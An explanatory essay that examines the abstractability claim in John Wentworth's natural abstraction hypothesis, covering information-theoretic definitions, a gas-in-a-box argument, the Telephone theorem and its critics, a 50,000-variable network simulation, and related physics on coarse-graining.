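# The abstractability claim in John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

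## What the claim says and why it was put forward

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why concepts such as "tree", "gear" or "temperature" work as well as they do. An abstraction is a description that omits most of a thing's details but still supports reliable predictions about it. According to the hypothesis, some abstractions fit the physical world so much better than others that people, and perhaps machines, end up using the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), has developed the idea in essays since 2020. *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his work, still describes natural abstraction as the main focus of his research.

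In April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each.

| Sub-claim | Wentworth's wording | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | "for most physical systems", the information relevant "far away" fits into "a summary much lower-dimensional than the system itself" | Simulate something realistic in low-level detail; measure whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional |
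| Human-compatibility | the summaries "are the abstractions used by humans in day-to-day thought/language" | Run the same kind of simulation; check whether that information picks out things people recognise |
| Convergence | "a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately-the-same summaries" | Train a predictor or agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions; look inside it for a model built from them |

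Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims. He thought convergence was more mathematical, a matter of proving which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, though he was not yet sure what the theorems should be. Both simulation experiments were hard to do by brute force, because calculating what information reaches distant parts means averaging over a huge number of noisy variables in between. He therefore planned to look for workable algorithms first, and hoped eventually to have a general instrument for detecting abstractions, "like a thermometer".

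People care about trees, cars and other people, but nobody knows how to define these things for a machine in terms of the underlying physics. If the hypothesis is true, many kinds of AI systems will learn roughly the same concepts as people, and researchers could specify those concepts precisely.

### A resistor, and the terms of the claim

A resistor in an electronic circuit contains a huge number of moving molecules, but an engineer can predict the rest of the circuit without knowing how any of them move. Ohm's law, V = IR, is enough. The voltage across the resistor equals the current through it times its resistance R, which is a single number. Wentworth's explanation is that noise in the intervening parts of the circuit wipes out all other information about the molecules before it can affect more distant parts.

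The resistor is a *system*, meaning any chunk of the world someone chooses to describe. Its *dimension* is the number of independent quantities needed to describe its condition. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth held up a water bottle as an example. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, about 6 × 10²³, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each one. But describing the bottle's location takes only three numbers, and describing its orientation takes three more. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the lid might be open, which adds a few more numbers but keeps the total in the single or low double digits.

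A *summary* is a function of the detailed state: feed in the state, get out something smaller. *Information* has its technical meaning. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. Write X for the detailed state of a system, f(X) for the summary and Y for something elsewhere. The summary keeps everything X can tell about Y if

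P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that someone who knows only the summary gives Y the same probabilities as someone who knows every molecule. In *Public Static* (2020), Wentworth asks for this to hold for every Y that is far from X.

The word "every" matters because it fixes the questions in advance. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and shopfronts, but people can still use it to find the shortest way to Central Park. If they could choose the questions after drawing the map, any scrap of paper would count as a good summary of any city, because they could pick only questions it happened to answer. Wentworth noticed this problem in his own first definition and fixed it by requiring the summary to work for everything far away, though it may fail for things nearby.

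Two variables are *far apart* when any influence between them must pass through many others, each with some noise of its own. This has little to do with physical distance. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, each with a total mass, a momentum and a centre of mass, and ignore how the matter inside them is arranged. But even a few microns can be far on a computer chip. To predict what will appear on the screen after typing "4+3", someone needs only the numbers encoded in the arithmetic unit, not the exact voltages. Variables can also be far apart in time. Wentworth's example in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) is a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, where the streets taken at the start affect the last leg only through the choice of highway and the time of arrival.

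Wentworth makes this exact using *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning more about the inside gives no further information about the outside. A closed surface around the resistor, followed through time, is a Markov blanket because no influence gets out without crossing it. The complete state of a sealed room at noon is another, separating the room's morning from its evening. If many blankets are nested one around another, "far away" means beyond a great many of them. Filan objected that the layers might be packed tightly or loosely, so counting them gives no unit of distance. Wentworth agreed, and his theorem concerns the information that survives in the limit as the number of layers grows.

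Filan also imagined a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Which information survives then depends on the direction in which one draws the blankets, and Wentworth accepts this too. The same is true of the resistor on a smaller scale. The circuit depends on its resistance, while the air temperature across the room depends very slightly on its heat. A summary that works for every distant variable has to include both, but it is still only a few numbers.

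### How much the claim asserts

The claim that the world is abstractable can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that useful small summaries exist. Even critics of Wentworth's research programme accept this, and street maps and circuit diagrams would be hard to explain otherwise. The strong reading is that for most systems a small summary holds nearly *all* the information relevant far away, so more detail would not much improve predictions about distant things. Wentworth's 2021 wording is the strong one, since he wrote of "the information" relevant far away, rather than some of it, and of "most" systems.

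Even the resistor satisfies the strong reading only within limits. According to MIT's *Lumped-Element Abstraction*, a set of lecture notes for engineering students, the standard resistor model accounts for the current in the conductor but neglects all electric and magnetic fields. Engineers regularly have to add such effects back in. This barely weakens the strong reading, because the correction usually takes only a few more numbers and doesn't require modelling the molecules. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raised a more serious problem, known as row hammer. By repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip, a program can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip the bits stored there. In this case, the detail that the digital summary leaves out changes what the computer does.

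It is hard to say whether row hammer counts against the claim, because Wentworth put no numbers on "most", "much lower-dimensional" or "far away". One exception doesn't refute a claim about most systems, and he gave no rule for counting systems. A reader who later reviewed the 2021 post made roughly this complaint, asking what would count as success or failure in the proposed tests.

Abstractability is also separate from the hypothesis's other two claims, though arguments for one often turn into arguments for another. A world could abstract well while the minds in it used different concepts, since one creature might lack the senses to detect the summaries, another might care about different things, and a third might have enough computing power to track the molecules instead. Minds could also share concepts in a world that abstracted badly, if they were built alike and made the same crude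 simplifications. A small summary also isn't enough to make something a concept. Filan mentioned the philosophers' example of a composite object made of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and somebody's hat. Its distant effects fit into a short list that combines the short lists for its three parts, but no language has a word for it. Evidence that people share concepts is therefore at most indirect evidence for abstractability, and *The Plan* treats the two lines of research separately, one starting from physical systems and the other from what neural networks learn.

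### The argument from science

Wentworth's broadest argument for abstractability is that science works. *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021), which he published three months before the three sub-claims, imagines early scientists studying a sled on a slope. For all they know, its speed could depend on any of billions of variables, from the angle of the hill and the weight of the sled to the phase of the moon and butterflies across the ocean. They standardise what they can, and find that with about a dozen variables held fixed, the sled reaches the same speed every time.

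The obvious complaint is that real hills are not standardised. Wentworth's reply is that the particular speed was never the interesting result. If a dozen variables suffice to predict it, nothing is left over for any other variable to explain. In the notation of information theory, with C for the controlled variables and Z for anything else in the universe,

I(speed; Z | C) ≤ H(speed | C).

The left side is the information Z adds about the speed once C is known, and the right side is the uncertainty about the speed that remains. When the right side is zero, the scientists can rule out the planets, the foxes and every variable nobody has thought of, without testing them one by one. The argument also holds when prediction is imperfect. If the scientists can predict the speed to within 1%, everything else in the universe can only help reduce that remaining 1% uncertainty.

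The other variables can still affect the sled. Rain on the other side of the mountain may well wet the slope, but it affects the sled through the slope's wetness, which is already one of the dozen variables. Wentworth makes the same point about biology, where removing one gene can shift the levels of most of the proteins in an organism, even though each protein interacts directly with only a few others.

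He also acknowledges that the scientists may have accidentally held something fixed, such as air pressure, and so wrongly believe that their dozen variables are complete. Repeating the experiment elsewhere can reveal such a variable, as he found when he got a surprising result measuring the acidity of purified water in Los Angeles. A variable that stays constant in every laboratory probably stays constant wherever people use sleds, so omitting it does little practical harm. But the list is complete only for conditions like those already tried.

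The sled example only partly supports the strong reading. It is a thought experiment, and "a dozen" is a guess at what a real experiment would need. More importantly, the scientists chose one outcome, the speed, and found the few variables that determine it, whereas abstractability requires a few numbers about one system to be enough for predicting *every* distant outcome. The example is still relevant, because "weight" and "material" each summarize an enormous number of atoms, and the same few properties keep appearing in predictions about quite different things. Wentworth relies on this repetition across the sciences, which is decent evidence, though each case covers only one outcome.

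Another worry is that scientists study what they can make sense of. A reader of *The Plan* gave the example of methanol, which freezes at about −98°C. Nobody can explain in a few steps why it does not freeze at −96°C. The answer depends on the detailed interactions of many molecules, which a computer can simulate but no diagram could usefully show. Textbooks therefore leave the question out, and a survey of them would find simple explanations everywhere. Another reader thought a rougher question, why −98 and not −108, might have a readable answer. The example is better evidence that explainable questions get selected than that abstraction fails, because a chemist filling a tank with methanol needs the freezing point, which is one number, but not its derivation.

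Wentworth partly concedes that people select systems that are easy to summarise. In slides for a talk, also titled *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he wrote that "we can pick the chunks" of the world so that their summaries are small, and that something like this must be true "pretty often" for science to work as it does. That seems right, but it is weaker than the 2021 claim. It could be true even if most chunks abstract badly and people have learned to work around them. We can't determine the proportion from the history of science, because nobody kept a record of the systems that scientists gave up on. A simulation can provide better evidence, because the experimenter can choose regions without first checking that they are easy to summarise.

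The social sciences look like an exception, since no one has found a dozen variables that determine an election or a bank run. Such variables may exist but be hard to find. Wentworth describes a biologist whose genetically identical yeast cultures flourish or die for no visible reason, until the age of the starting cells turns out to account for most of the difference. Before that discovery, yeast growth would have looked like an exception too. But there is reason to expect societies to be harder to summarize than yeast, because memory and writing preserve small details and carry them far. A remark in a private meeting can move a market months later. Noise wipes out information about individual molecules in a resistor, but it has much less effect on details that people remember or write down.

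None of this contradicts the claim as worded, which only compares the size of the summary with the size of the system. A summary of a city might need a billion numbers and still be far smaller than a list of the city's atoms. But it would be far too big for anyone to use, and the argument from science doesn't support summaries of that size, because it rests on summaries that scientists did manage to use.

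## A gas in a box: what chaos erases and what lasts

Wentworth's standard example of a system that abstracts well is a gas in a sealed box. Its advantage over the sled is that physics can explain why the details stop mattering. An exact description of a mole of gas takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its velocity. In *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that after a short time only three numbers are useful for predicting what the gas will do: its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

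### How collisions erase the details

Picture the molecules as hard balls. An observer who is slightly wrong about the position of one ball will misjudge where it strikes the next, and so get the angle of the rebound slightly wrong. The ball then flies a long way, compared with its own size, before it hits anything else, and the small error in angle becomes a larger error in position. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) gives a formula for balls of radius r that travel an average distance l between collisions. If Δb is the initial uncertainty about how far off-centre a collision will be, then after n collisions it has grown to

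Δb (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ.

*Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) estimates the effect for air, whose molecules are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Its figures imply that the error grows roughly tenfold with each collision. Suppose the initial error is 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. After 25 collisions the error is as wide as a molecule, so the observer can no longer tell which molecule will be hit next. After 35 collisions it is large enough to see. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, so 35 collisions take about ten nanoseconds.

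Better instruments barely help, because each tenfold gain in precision lets the observer predict only one more collision. Quantum mechanics also rules out perfect precision, even for an ideal observer, because the molecules don't have exact positions. According to *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021), the molecules of a thin gas quickly spread out and become entangled with one another, even if each starts in a well-defined place.

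The total energy stays the same because one molecule in a collision gains exactly what the other loses. The number of molecules and the volume stay the same as long as the box is sealed and rigid. Total momentum changes because the walls keep pushing molecules back. In a perfectly smooth spherical container, the gas would also keep the three numbers that make up its angular momentum. Wentworth allows for this, and would include any other conserved quantity that physicists found.

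Given the three numbers, the best prediction of a single molecule's velocity is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a velocity v is proportional to exp(−mv²/2kT). Here m is the molecule's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, which follows from the energy per molecule. The three numbers also give the pressure, which is p = 2E/3V for a gas of single atoms such as helium. A mole of helium with 3,700 joules of energy in a 24.5-litre box therefore has a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, roughly that of the atmosphere, whatever the individual atoms are doing.

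"A short time" means nanoseconds for chaos to erase the paths of individual molecules, but it can mean minutes for a warm patch in one corner of the box to fade. Until the patch fades, a good prediction requires a map of temperature, density and flow, which might take thousands or millions of numbers. That is far more than the three needed once the gas has settled, but still a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴ needed to describe every molecule.

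The argument also has a gap. Newton's laws work backwards as well as forwards, so the exact state of an isolated gas determines its exact state at every earlier moment. Strictly speaking, collisions preserve the information about where the molecules started, but they turn it into extremely fine relations among the positions and velocities of huge numbers of molecules. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) argues that collisions create correlations as well as randomness, so the dynamics alone can't make the molecules statistically independent.

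The details are truly lost only if noise from outside, such as the jostling of the walls, scrambles the fine relations, or if nobody can measure those relations well enough to use them. Wentworth's argument assumes an observer with at least some uncertainty about the gas, which is surely true of any real observer. But this makes it an argument about the information observers can use, so a critic can ask how much depends on the observer.

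### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth generalised the argument in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), after his attempts to calculate abstractions using linear approximations failed because of chaos. The name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line and see how it has changed by the end. His physical example is judging a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The temperature is the message, and it passes through many layers of air. Each layer may change it in a predictable way, such as by always being cooler than the toaster, and the observer can correct for that. But random currents also add noise that no one can remove.

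The starting state is X₀, and the successive layers are X₁, X₂ and so on. If each layer is a Markov blanket, the layers form a *Markov chain*, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. P(X₀ | Xₜ) gives the probabilities that someone who has seen only layer t would assign to the possible starting states. By the theorem, these probabilities converge as t grows, so someone who looks at a still more distant layer will reach almost the same conclusions about the starting state.

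Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, turned his informal argument into a full proof. It begins with a standard result, the data processing inequality, which says that passing a message on cannot add information about its source:

I(X₀; Xₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X₀; Xₜ).

Mutual information can never be negative. If it starts out finite, it can only fall so far, and must eventually level off. Beyond some layer, the further loss over any number of steps k is therefore as small as anyone likes. For a Markov chain this loss has a simple meaning:

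I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ).

The right side is the information that the nearer layer, Xₜ, adds about the starting layer, X₀, when the farther layer, Xₜ₊ₖ, is already known. When it is almost zero, knowing both layers is hardly better than knowing the farther one alone, so P(X₀ | Xₜ) and P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₖ) must nearly agree.

Lang had already proved an exact version for variables with finitely many possible values, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. Two neighbouring layers contain equal amounts of information about the start if and only if some function of one equals some function of the other with probability 1, and these functions contain all the information the layers have about the start. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. For the gas, the layers are snapshots at successive times, and one constraint is that the energy at noon equals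 the energy a minute later.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth summed up the theorem by saying that all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. One of his own examples shows that this is too simple. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throws the third away, then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a small random error, so no string matches its parent exactly. But the number of strings doubles each round, and their errors partly cancel. If the typical error of a cut is one millimetre, the average length of the latest batch stays within about a millimetre of the original length, however many rounds have passed. The average also changes less and less from one round to the next.

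The string example resembles the gas, where many molecules together determine the temperature. Physicists since Josiah Willard Gibbs have described gases in equilibrium by their conserved quantities, and Wentworth treats the success of that method as evidence for his claim. His theorem extends the idea from distance in time to distance in any direction.

### Conserved information need not be small

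A small example shows what the theorem leaves open. Start with 100 fair coin tosses, recorded as 100 bits, and pass the record down a chain. At each step, copy three of the bits exactly and flip each of the other 97 with probability 0.1. After t steps, the chance that one of the noisy bits differs from its original value is

pₜ = (1 − 0.8ᵗ)/2,

and the bit still carries 1 − H(pₜ) bits of information about the original, where H(p) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Together the 97 noisy bits carry about 51.5 bits after one step and 0.8 after ten. Now change the example so that 97 bits are copied exactly and only three are noisy.

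| Steps | Information left, 3 bits copied and 97 noisy | Information left, 97 bits copied and 3 noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 54.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 34.0 | 98.0 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 97.2 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 97.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 97.0 |

The theorem holds in both columns. In each, the information falls, levels off and ends up in the bits that the chain copies exactly. But the first chain's final summary is three bits long, while the second's is 97, nearly as large as the whole system. If the chain copied all 100 bits, the theorem would still hold, but the summary would leave nothing out.

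Even in the first chain, a three-bit summary is never quite exact. After ten steps, each noisy bit is still slightly more likely than not to have its original value, so the best possible prediction of the record at that point uses all 100 starting bits. Leaving out the 97 noisy bits loses only 0.8 bits of information. At a finite distance, then, a small summary usually keeps nearly all the information, which fits the strong reading of abstractability but not a requirement that the summary be exact.

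Wentworth at first claimed more for the theorem, writing that abstractability was "now basically proven", provided the proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical. But he added that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Jenner and colleagues objected that the theorem doesn't cover the dimension, which is the whole point of the claim. They agree that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but think the evidence for this comes from examples and intuition rather than the theorems.

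Wentworth accepted the criticism. He replied that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had treated "deterministic constraints" as more or less implying "low-dimensional" because of his intuitions from physics. He wrote that, in hindsight, this was "arguably not true in general at all".

The gas example still holds despite the concession, because its short list depends on the physical fact that a gas conserves very few quantities, not on the theorem. Other materials preserve much more. In window glass, each atom vibrates around a more or less fixed place in an irregular arrangement, most of which can last for years. Predicting next year's arrangement from today's would take several numbers for every few atoms, which is not "much lower-dimensional" than the glass itself. Hard disks are similar because they are designed to preserve detailed arrangements.

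Wentworth could answer that almost none of this detail leaves the glass, and that someone across the room needs only its shape, colour and a few other properties. That seems right for distance in space. But his definition also counts distance in time, and over time the glass looks more like the second column of the table than the first. The theorem can't be used to determine how common such systems are, because that is a question about physics.

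### What matters at a finite distance

The theorem describes what happens as the number of layers goes to infinity, but people use abstractions at ordinary distances. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a rotating gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy, and by the end of the universe the speed will have no effect on anything. If only information that lasts forever counted, the gear's rotation would be no better an abstraction than the motion of one of its atoms.

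The same thing happens in the chain of bits if we add ten bits that each flip with probability one in a million per step. After 1,000 steps they still carry about 9.9 of their 10 bits of information, so a useful summary at that distance would include them. After ten million steps they carry almost none. The theorem describes the limit, so it doesn't distinguish them from the bits that became useless after ten steps.

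The proof implies that a finite chain starting with 100 bits of information can't lose a whole bit at more than 100 of its steps, so in a chain of 10,000 steps, at least 9,900 must lose less than one bit each. There must therefore be long stretches where little is lost, and useful abstractions may be found there. But a mole of gas has a state that holds more than 10²⁴ bits, so the same reasoning allows a loss of one bit at each of 10²⁴ steps and doesn't guarantee such stretches at the distances people care about.

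Wentworth agreed with this objection too, and said that finite approximations had become a major focus of his work. He later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. Another researcher questioned him about a related theorem that requires infinitely many variables, asking how it could explain a concept like "window" when there are only finitely many windows. He made the same objection to the Telephone theorem.

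This objection is weaker for the gas, because chaos makes an individual molecule's path unpredictable in practice within twenty-five collisions. So the physical argument covers the finite case better than the theorem Wentworth built on it, at least for systems as chaotic as a gas.

### Whether the observer chooses the summary

Wentworth says the three numbers are a property of the gas itself, and that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at them. A philosophical critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis published in February 2026 denies this. Its main target is *coarse-graining*, the practice of lumping together states that differ only in fine detail. To calculate a gas's entropy, a measure of how many detailed states are compatible with its overall condition, physicists divide the continuous range of positions and velocities into cells and count the cells. Classical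 mechanics doesn't determine how big the cells should be. If physicists track the exact probabilities instead, the entropy of an isolated gas never rises. The critique concludes that thermodynamics partly reflects the observer's chosen level of description, and that another observer might choose a different one.

The objection is fair about entropy, and it exposes the gap in the chaos argument, since exact dynamics erase nothing. But Wentworth's list doesn't include entropy. It includes total energy, number of molecules and volume, which are the same however anyone draws the cells. Using smaller cells adds a constant to the entropy of a given amount of gas and leaves the predicted pressure unchanged. An observer who recorded temperature, pressure and volume instead could convert one list into the other.

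The collision figures also show that extra precision helps an observer only briefly. Suppose one observer knows the molecules' positions to within the width of a molecule and another knows them to within 10⁻³⁵ metres. The second observer's advantage lasts about 25 collisions, or less than ten nanoseconds, after which neither can follow the individual molecules. An observer who could measure and use all the fine correlations would escape this limit, but would need to know something close to the complete state of the gas.

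According to the critique, temperature also has no single microscopic meaning. In a simple gas it measures the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a box full of light also has a temperature and contains no molecules. This is a bigger problem for defining temperature by one microscopic property than for abstractability, which requires each system to have a small summary but doesn't require different systems to share one.

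Physics fixes a short list for each period, but the observer chooses how far ahead to predict, and this choice can change the list. Hydrogen and oxygen can sit mixed at room temperature for years, and predicting the gas during that time requires knowing the amount of each. After a spark turns most of the mixture into water, the original amounts matter only because they set the total numbers of hydrogen and oxygen atoms.

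## A network of 50,000 random variables: measuring the size of the summary

We know the short list for a gas from physics, but we have no such list for most systems. So in April 2021 Wentworth built an artificial system simple enough to calculate the summary directly, and described the result in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. The calculation is usually intractable, but it becomes routine matrix arithmetic if every variable follows a bell curve and depends on its neighbours only through weighted sums. He pictured the system as a solid object whose molecules push and pull on one another while heat jostles them.

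### How the simulation worked

The network had 50,000 variables, placed at random points on a flat surface. A standard procedure, Delaunay triangulation, joined nearby points into a mesh of triangles. Each link had a direction, which gave each variable a few "parents". A variable's value was a weighted sum of its parents' values plus its own random noise. Wentworth drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. He chose a flat mesh because it resembles physical space, where most pairs of points are far apart.

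He then picked two distant neighbourhoods, X with 109 variables and Y with 129, and calculated the covariance of every variable in one with every variable in the other. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For variables that average zero, the best prediction of Y from X is

E[Y | X] = Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ X,

where Σ_YX is the table of covariances between the neighbourhoods and Σ_XX is the table within X. In a linear network with bell-curve noise, the state of X changes this prediction but never changes the uncertainty that remains around it. The right side therefore contains everything X can tell about Y. It has as many independent components as the rank of Σ_YX, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. If the rank is three, three weighted sums of the 109 variables make a complete summary. If it is 109, every variable matters.

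Wentworth found the rank with a singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into pairs of patterns, one in each neighbourhood, and measures how strongly the two patterns in each pair are linked. Each nonzero strength, or singular value, adds one dimension to the summary. He did the same for the first neighbourhood and a third one elsewhere in the network.

| Order of size | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
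|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| 2 | 122 | 59 billion |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251 million |
| 4 | 0.001 | 2,239 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.000005 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.0000000005 | 0.02 |

In the first comparison Wentworth counted at most seven nonzero values and thought three more likely, because the rest were small enough to be rounding errors. In the second he counted at most eight, and again thought three more likely. The two leading patterns in the first neighbourhood were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996, so two of the three numbers that mattered to one distant region also mattered to the other. Other runs usually gave between two and five dimensions. The main failures came when the program happened to pick neighbourhoods that touched or overlapped.

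The variables on the edge of a neighbourhood form a Markov blanket, so they are automatically a complete summary of what lies inside, and the calculation might only have found the edge. To rule this out, Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood step by step. The number of variables on the edge kept growing, but the number in the summary stayed flat.

### What counts as zero

The count of three depends on the cutoff. Wentworth ignored values smaller than about a hundred-millionth of the largest, since he didn't trust the arithmetic below that. With a cutoff of one thousandth of the largest value, the first comparison would have one dimension and the second would have two.

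The exact rank is probably well above three. Random weights almost never cancel perfectly, so each separate route between two neighbourhoods tends to add a dimension, and a mesh has many routes. The small summary therefore fits the strong reading of abstractability only if the dimensions it leaves out carry little information, like the noisy bits in the coin-toss chain.

The singular values don't settle that, because covariance depends on scale. One bell-curve variable gives −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information about another, where ρ is their correlation. Two variables with variance 1 and covariance 0.2 share about 0.03 bits, while two with variance one million and covariance 600,000 share about 0.32 bits. The second covariance is three million times the first, but the shared information is only about eleven times as large. A better test would rank the dimensions by correlation and add up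 the bits lost by dropping the weak ones.

A reader of the original proposal doubted that a summary must have a sharply defined number of dimensions. He thought it more useful to ask how much information each extra dimension adds. Even for a gas, someone who already knows the three standard numbers can predict slightly better by checking for air currents in the box. The gain from each extra dimension may drop suddenly at some point, but it doesn't have to. Another reader gave an example from botany, where two dimensions capture about 80% of the variation in roughly eight traits of plant species, such as seed size and height. It isn't obvious why a botanist should stop at two dimensions rather than one or three. The steep fall in the network's values is some evidence for a sharp drop, but only in an artificial system that Wentworth designed.

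### How much depends on locality

Wentworth also tried networks without spatial structure, in which any two variables may be linked. If each of 50,000 variables has six links, as in the mesh, most pairs are only about six steps apart, whereas the mesh is more than 200 variables across. He expected such networks to abstract badly because so few variables are far apart. The summaries grew only to about 10 or 12 dimensions, but the agreement between different distant neighbourhoods became inconsistent.

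This may be a sign that small summaries are common even where physical space doesn't help. It also makes the main result less impressive, because the method returned a fairly small number where the theory predicted a larger one. Something other than distance must be at least partly responsible for the small summaries.

The weights may be responsible. Wentworth explained that with small weights noise wipes out everything, and with large ones a single pattern dominates the network. He called both cases "boring-and-obvious" and set the weights at what he took to be the boundary, reasoning that a system that abstracts well there should do so anywhere. A triangular mesh has about three links per variable, so each variable has three parents on average. With weights of variance 2/3, a variable's expected variance is about 3 × 2/3 = 2 times that of a parent, plus noise. Rare large weights inflate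 this average, so typical growth is slower. Still, the singular values were in the hundreds of billions, so the weights seem to have been above the boundary, where a small summary is less surprising.

Wentworth has since said his best guess for the main condition is locality, meaning that things influence one another only through what lies between them. He would expect similar abstractions in a universe with very different physics but the same kind of locality. He pointed out that even social networks and the networks of reactions in a cell, which look like exceptions, contain clusters and modules, and so are more local than a random graph.

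The network also contains nothing that pursues a goal. One commenter pointed out that living things and machines often adjust many parts together to keep one quantity steady, as a body does with its temperature. Random weights would hardly ever produce such coordination. Wentworth expected this coordination to help, because a system that regulates a quantity has to make information about that quantity available wherever it is needed, but the simulation doesn't test this.

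### The tests that followed

The next step was to extend the method to more realistic systems by treating small regions as approximately linear, but this didn't work for chaotic systems. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth explained that a chaotic system repeatedly returns close to an earlier state without ever repeating it exactly. Within a small region, neighbouring paths look almost straight, and one can measure how fast they separate. But whether they later loop back and mix depends on what happens outside that region, so a linear approximation within it can't show which information chaos will erase.

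Wentworth had also suggested that volunteers simulate an object made of many small elements, calculate how each final position and momentum depends on each initial one, and look for a small number of strong patterns. A reader tried this with hundreds of particles over more than 1,000 steps. The values grew enormously even for an arrangement that looked stable, though the reader had not yet ruled out a programming error. Wentworth suspected that the cause was chaos among the individual particles.

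Another attempt used the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all follow the same simple rule. Wentworth reported in a 2022 update that he and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, had both tried to calculate the game's abstractions, and that this "basically did not work". He gave no reason. The game is an awkward case for his theory, since it has no noise and no law like conservation of energy. A small moving pattern called a glider can carry the effect of one changed cell across any distance, or disappear in a collision and leave no trace.

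According to the same update, an experiment on an image-generating neural network had gone "quite well". Wentworth had not written up either experiment, so nobody else can check that result or learn much from the other experiment. In 2024 he and a colleague spent several weeks applying newer mathematics to fluid flow, without a notable result.

*The Plan* lists several open problems for physical systems. Even with a complete summary of the long-range information, Wentworth doesn't know how to generate a realistic sample of the fine detail in a small region. He also has no general way to find the laws that relate the numbers in a summary to one another. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the realistic simulation test of abstractability that he proposed in 2021.

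### Related results from physics

Physicists have measured a similar shrinkage in models they already used for other purposes. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) studied a model of diffusion, in which particles hop at random between sites, and a model of a magnet. They asked how precisely an observer could infer the microscopic rules from large-scale behaviour. In both models, a few combinations of parameters stayed easy to measure at large scales, while the rest came to have almost no visible effect.

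Suppose a particle starts at a known point and at each step moves up to three places left or right, or stays put. Seven probabilities describe these moves, and since they must add up to one, six are free. An equivalent description uses six numbers for the shape of the distribution of moves, starting with its average, spread and lopsidedness. One sighting of the particle after a large number of steps, t, gives an amount of information about the nth number that is roughly proportional to t²⁻ⁿ.

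| Feature of the hopping rule | Change in information from step 100 to step 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Average (drift) | 100 times more |
| Spread (diffusion constant) | no change |
| Lopsidedness | 100 times less |
| Fourth number | 10,000 times less |
| Fifth number | 1 million times less |
| Sixth number | 100 million times less |

An experimenter would need to watch 100 times as many particles to measure the lopsidedness at step 10,000 as precisely as at step 100. For most purposes the drift and the diffusion constant are enough, whatever the other four numbers are.

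The magnet in the study was a generalised Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence one another. A follow-up, *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017), found that the parameters that matter at large scales behave differently from the rest when an observer blurs out fine detail, and that this doesn't depend on how the parameters are written. Machta and colleagues argue that models with many parameters in other sciences have the same hierarchy, which would explain why simple theories so often work.

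This is good evidence for something close to abstractability, but it concerns a different kind of dimension. The physicists counted the parameters of a rule, such as the chance of hopping left, whereas Wentworth counts the quantities needed to describe a system's present state. The two counts overlap for the resistor, whose resistance is a fixed property of the material, but differ for a hard disk, which follows simple rules but takes many quantities to describe.

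Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied states rather than parameters, using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional relative. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell that records only part of the block's state. This works if the coarse row follows its own rule, so that running the original and then simplifying gives exactly the same result as simplifying first and then running the coarse rule.

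In rule 128, for example, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. If we group the cells in pairs and call a pair black only if both its cells are black, two steps of the original correspond to one step of the row of pairs, which also follows rule 128. Israeli and Goldenfeld had already found, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, that the method works even for some automata that can carry out any computation. In general there is no shortcut for predicting such an automaton in full detail. They also argue that almost every automaton can be simplified this way if the blocks are large enough.

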